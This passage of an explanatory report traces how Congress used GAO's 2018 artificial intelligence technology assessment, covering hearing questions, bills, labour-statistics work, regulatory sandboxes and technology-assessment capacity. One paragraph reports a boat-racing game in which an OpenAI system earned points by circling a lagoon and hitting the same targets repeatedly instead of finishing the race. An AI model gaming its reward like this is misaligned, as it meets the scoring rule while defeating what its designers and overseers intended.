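Of the six opening statements, only Daniel Lipinski's mentioned GAO's assessment. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's record, he gave a fair paraphrase of its four research areas. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI would generate 2.3 million jobs by 2020.

After the hearing, four members sent Persons ten questions, counting the lettered parts separately. In seven of the answers, GAO wrote that it had not addressed the matter or had not addressed it directly.

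GAO told Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, that its assessment did not explicitly address three of his four questions. In one of them, Dunn asked how confidently anyone could guarantee against AIs "that are psychopaths". He had read about Norman, an AI system that gave frightening labels to new pictures after researchers at the MIT Media Lab trained it on frightening images. GAO answered that its assessment "did not explicitly address this issue", and referred him to the assessment's material on ethical decision making.

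Dunn put the same questions to Greg Brockman and Jaime Carbonell, who gave better answers. Carbonell called Norman a publicity stunt. He wrote that a learning system given misleading data will end up confused, and that the only protection is to give it information that is mostly true and balanced. Brockman agreed that the researchers had produced Norman's behaviour on purpose, and warned against treating it as evidence that such traits might emerge on their own.

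Dunn also asked whether someone would create an algorithm that overrides its data. Carbonell said yes, and explained that a neural network can forget what it learned earlier if it gets an overwhelming amount of new data. His research included networks that obey fixed rules while they continue to learn. Brockman described a boat-racing game in which OpenAI had trained a system to get the highest score, expecting it to finish the race quickly. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. The system had not ignored its data, since it was getting the points its designers had told it to get.

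GAO answered that the issue "would have to be considered as part of developing an ethical framework", which isn't much use to someone asking a technical question. Persons had a degree in computer science and could surely have explained how training data shapes a system's behaviour, but GAO seems to have kept to what the forum had discussed.

GAO's audits gave members findings that were easier to act on than anything in its AI study. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked how to train more people for an economy that depends on AI. Part of GAO's answer came from a recent audit of federal programmes for science and engineering education. The audit found that the interagency body in charge of the federal strategy had not reviewed the programmes' performance assessments or reported how many people from underrepresented groups took part, although the law required both. Rosen could take these findings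 directly to the responsible officials and ask for an explanation.

### The House Oversight white paper

On 25 September 2018 the leaders of a House Oversight subcommittee on information technology released a white paper on AI, *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). Its definition of narrow AI quotes a 2016 White House report. The supporting footnote, the paper's first, adds GAO's assessment as a "see also", with a slight error in the report number.

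Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, went on to discuss jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. GAO's forum had touched on all four, but Hurd and Kelly did not cite GAO on any of them. For jobs they used studies by McKinsey, Oxford University, the OECD and Deloitte. The Oxford researchers had estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at risk of automation, while the OECD had found that about 14 per cent of jobs in its member countries were at high risk.

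Some of the recommendations are close to what Persons had told the Science Committee. Hurd and Kelly wanted government agencies to ensure that the algorithms they use for important decisions about people are "accountable and inspectable", which overlaps with GAO's interest in explainable AI. But they took the point from one of their own witnesses, Charles Isbell of the Georgia Institute of Technology. They had begun their hearings in February 2018, before GAO published anything, so they had their own experts to cite by September.

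### Bills on AI in 2018

Barbara Comstock mentioned two bills in her opening statement, and neither can have come from the testimony.

The first was the *AI JOBS Act of 2018*, which would have made the Secretary of Labor report to Congress on AI and the workforce. ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank, reported that ten members, including Comstock, introduced it on 18 January 2018. GAO published its assessment ten weeks later. The bill's first requirement was for the Secretary to outline the data needed to analyse AI's impact and state whether those data were available. So some members had already noticed the data gap that GAO's experts complained about.

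The bill died in committee, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (2018). Its main sponsor, Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, reintroduced it in 2019. He later offered an *AI JOBS Act of 2021* as an amendment to a larger bill. The amendment had the same opening words as the original bill and the same one-year deadline for the report.

Comstock's other bill would have reauthorised NIST, the federal standards institute, and directed it to support the development of AI and data science. She introduced it on the day of the hearing, and she and Lamar Smith, who chaired the full committee, both described its AI provisions before Persons spoke. The March assessment, which the same committee had requested, could have influenced the bill, but Comstock did not credit it when she announced the bill. The committee approved the bill unanimously and the House passed it, but it died in a Senate committee.

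Current law requires NIST's director to "continue to support the development of artificial intelligence and data science", which is almost exactly how Smith described Comstock's bill in 2018. If the wording came from an earlier bill, it was probably hers.

The same law requires the director to carry out work under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a programme to coordinate federal AI research. That act covers standards and training, as did both GAO's assessment and a 2016 White House research plan that Lipinski described at the hearing. The overlap is too general to show that Congress took anything in the act from Persons.

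### Federal data on AI and jobs

Persons had suggested that the Bureau of Labor Statistics could ask better questions about how AI affects employment. Two days later, the Senate Appropriations Committee seemed to agree, complaining in *Senate Report 115-289* of "insufficient data" on how technology was affecting American workers. It encouraged the bureau to develop a strategy for understanding automation and AI, and gave it 90 days from the spending bill's enactment to report on its progress.

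The close timing is almost certainly a coincidence. The committee did not mention GAO in that passage. Its subcommittee had also taken up the spending bill on 26 June, the day Persons testified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of FY2019 LHHS Appropriations*. Senate staff are unlikely to have turned House testimony into a new instruction within two days.

GAO's own follow-up is more closely connected to the findings. In its written statement for the hearing, GAO promised a study of automation and the labour market in early 2019, and it published *Workforce Automation* (2019) that March. The hearing did not prompt the study, since a different GAO team was already working on it when Persons testified. But *Workforce Automation* took up the forum's complaint about missing data, and it could make a recommendation because it was an ordinary GAO report rather than a technology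 assessment.

The main finding was that federal data record changes in employment but not their causes. If a factory cut its staff from 100 to 80, the statistics would show 20 fewer jobs, but not whether the factory had bought robots or lost a customer. GAO therefore looked for indirect evidence. From 2010 to 2016, the occupations that researchers considered easiest to automate did not lose jobs at a meaningfully higher rate than others, though GAO cautioned that it might be too soon to see an effect.

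GAO also interviewed managers at 16 firms that used advanced technologies. A medical centre said it had eliminated 17 positions by using robots to move linen and waste, and had shifted the workers to other jobs. An appliance manufacturer had begun making more of its own parts and added production workers. GAO acknowledged that 16 firms cannot represent the whole economy, but the interviews show what a good survey would have to ask about.

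GAO recommended that the Department of Labor develop ways to systematically track how technology affects workers. The department agreed, and GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fiscal Year 2020 Activities in Support of Measuring the Effects* reports that the bureau hired the polling company Gallup to review the research, identify gaps in the data and propose ways to fill them. In June 2020 the bureau held a conference where six experts, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, reviewed Gallup's work. The experts suggested adding questions about tasks and technology to a survey of households and questions about technology to a survey of employers. The bureau then formed working groups to consider these ideas.

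The bureau presented this work as its response to the Senate committee. GAO listed the same Gallup report, conference and working groups as evidence that the department had carried out GAO's recommendation. Both may be right, but the Senate committee had asked first, so some of the work would probably have gone ahead without GAO.

"Implemented" also suggests more than the recommendation required. The department did make some practical changes, such as publishing employment projections every year instead of every two years. But GAO had asked it only to develop ways of tracking the effects, so the department could satisfy the recommendation without tracking them.

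In June 2026 Tim Walberg, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on education and the workforce, drafted the *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act*. Its findings list what the bureau's programmes were not designed to measure adequately and on time, including employers' adoption of AI, workers' use of it, and its effects on hiring, hours and wages. These are more or less the questions that Persons could not answer in 2018. Walberg acknowledges in the bill that other agencies collect some related data. The Census Bureau, for example, started asking firms about advanced technologies the month Persons testified.

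Walberg did not cite GAO. The bill would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to start collecting statistics on AI use within 18 months of becoming law. Even if Congress had passed it on the day of the draft, the deadline would have been December 2027, more than nine years after the hearing.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Letting firms test AI under relaxed rules has become a much more popular idea since 2018. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for regulatory sandboxes, with support from agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration. That September, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let a company ask the White House science office for a two-year waiver from a federal rule that hindered its AI product. The company would have to describe the risks and how it would limit them, and the agency responsible for the rule would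 review the request.

Another bill from July 2025, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, is closer to what GAO's forum had discussed. It would require financial regulators to set up programmes in which a bank could test an AI project under an alternative compliance plan that the regulator had approved. The forum participant who argued for sandboxes was also talking about finance.

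That participant is unlikely to have inspired either bill. GAO's written statement for the hearing reported the participant's remark that there was already "a worldwide movement" to create sandboxes in finance, and Britain's financial regulator had opened one in 2016. A senator in 2025 could have got the idea from many places, and a forum in July 2017 is among the less likely ones.

The forum's version was also meant to show regulators which rules worked, and that purpose is easy to neglect. A waiver helps a company immediately, but the regulator learns from it only if someone measures what happens without the rule. Cruz's bill would have the science office report to Congress on the waivers. The usefulness of those reports would depend on whether the companies had collected data on harm as well as sales.

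### Foster's complaint about old advice

Bill Foster was the only member who questioned how Congress had got the findings. He thought GAO had brought together a good set of experts, but Congress was hearing their opinions a year later, and he said that in AI even a year made them "sort of dated". He wanted Congress to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which he remembered as a source of "immediate, high-bandwidth advice".

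Foster asked whether anyone on the panel thought Congress had enough technical expertise to deal with issues like AI. Persons began to answer, but Randy Weber interrupted, saying "I can answer that." Foster then answered the question himself, calling the lack of expertise "a huge problem" and blaming cuts to the number and pay of congressional staff.

His complaint about the delay was fair for some of the findings. On the trend that Brockman presented, the computing power used in the largest training runs would have grown about tenfold between the forum and the hearing. That matters for a forecast about general AI, but much less for the advice on jobs data or sandboxes, which was no worse in June 2018 than it had been the previous July. Reviving the old office might not have produced findings much faster, because its full assessments often took more than a year, which critics complained about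 while it existed.

Congress chose to build up GAO rather than restart the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2018, Senate appropriators encouraged GAO to give its science and technology work a more prominent office, and in January 2019 GAO created a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO lists Persons as the team's former managing director. Later in 2019, House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart OTA, but the final spending law did not include the money.

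The new team produced the health-care work that Persons had announced. GAO and the National Academy of Medicine published assessments of AI in drug development (2019), patient care (2020) and medical diagnosis (2022). All three gave Congress policy options, which the 2018 assessment had lacked.

In April 2025 GAO published *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects*, a technology assessment of the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. GAO found that developers disclosed little about their systems' energy and water use, and it listed better collection and reporting of such data as one policy option. A few months later House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half. Congress rejected the cut that November and kept the budget at about $812 million.
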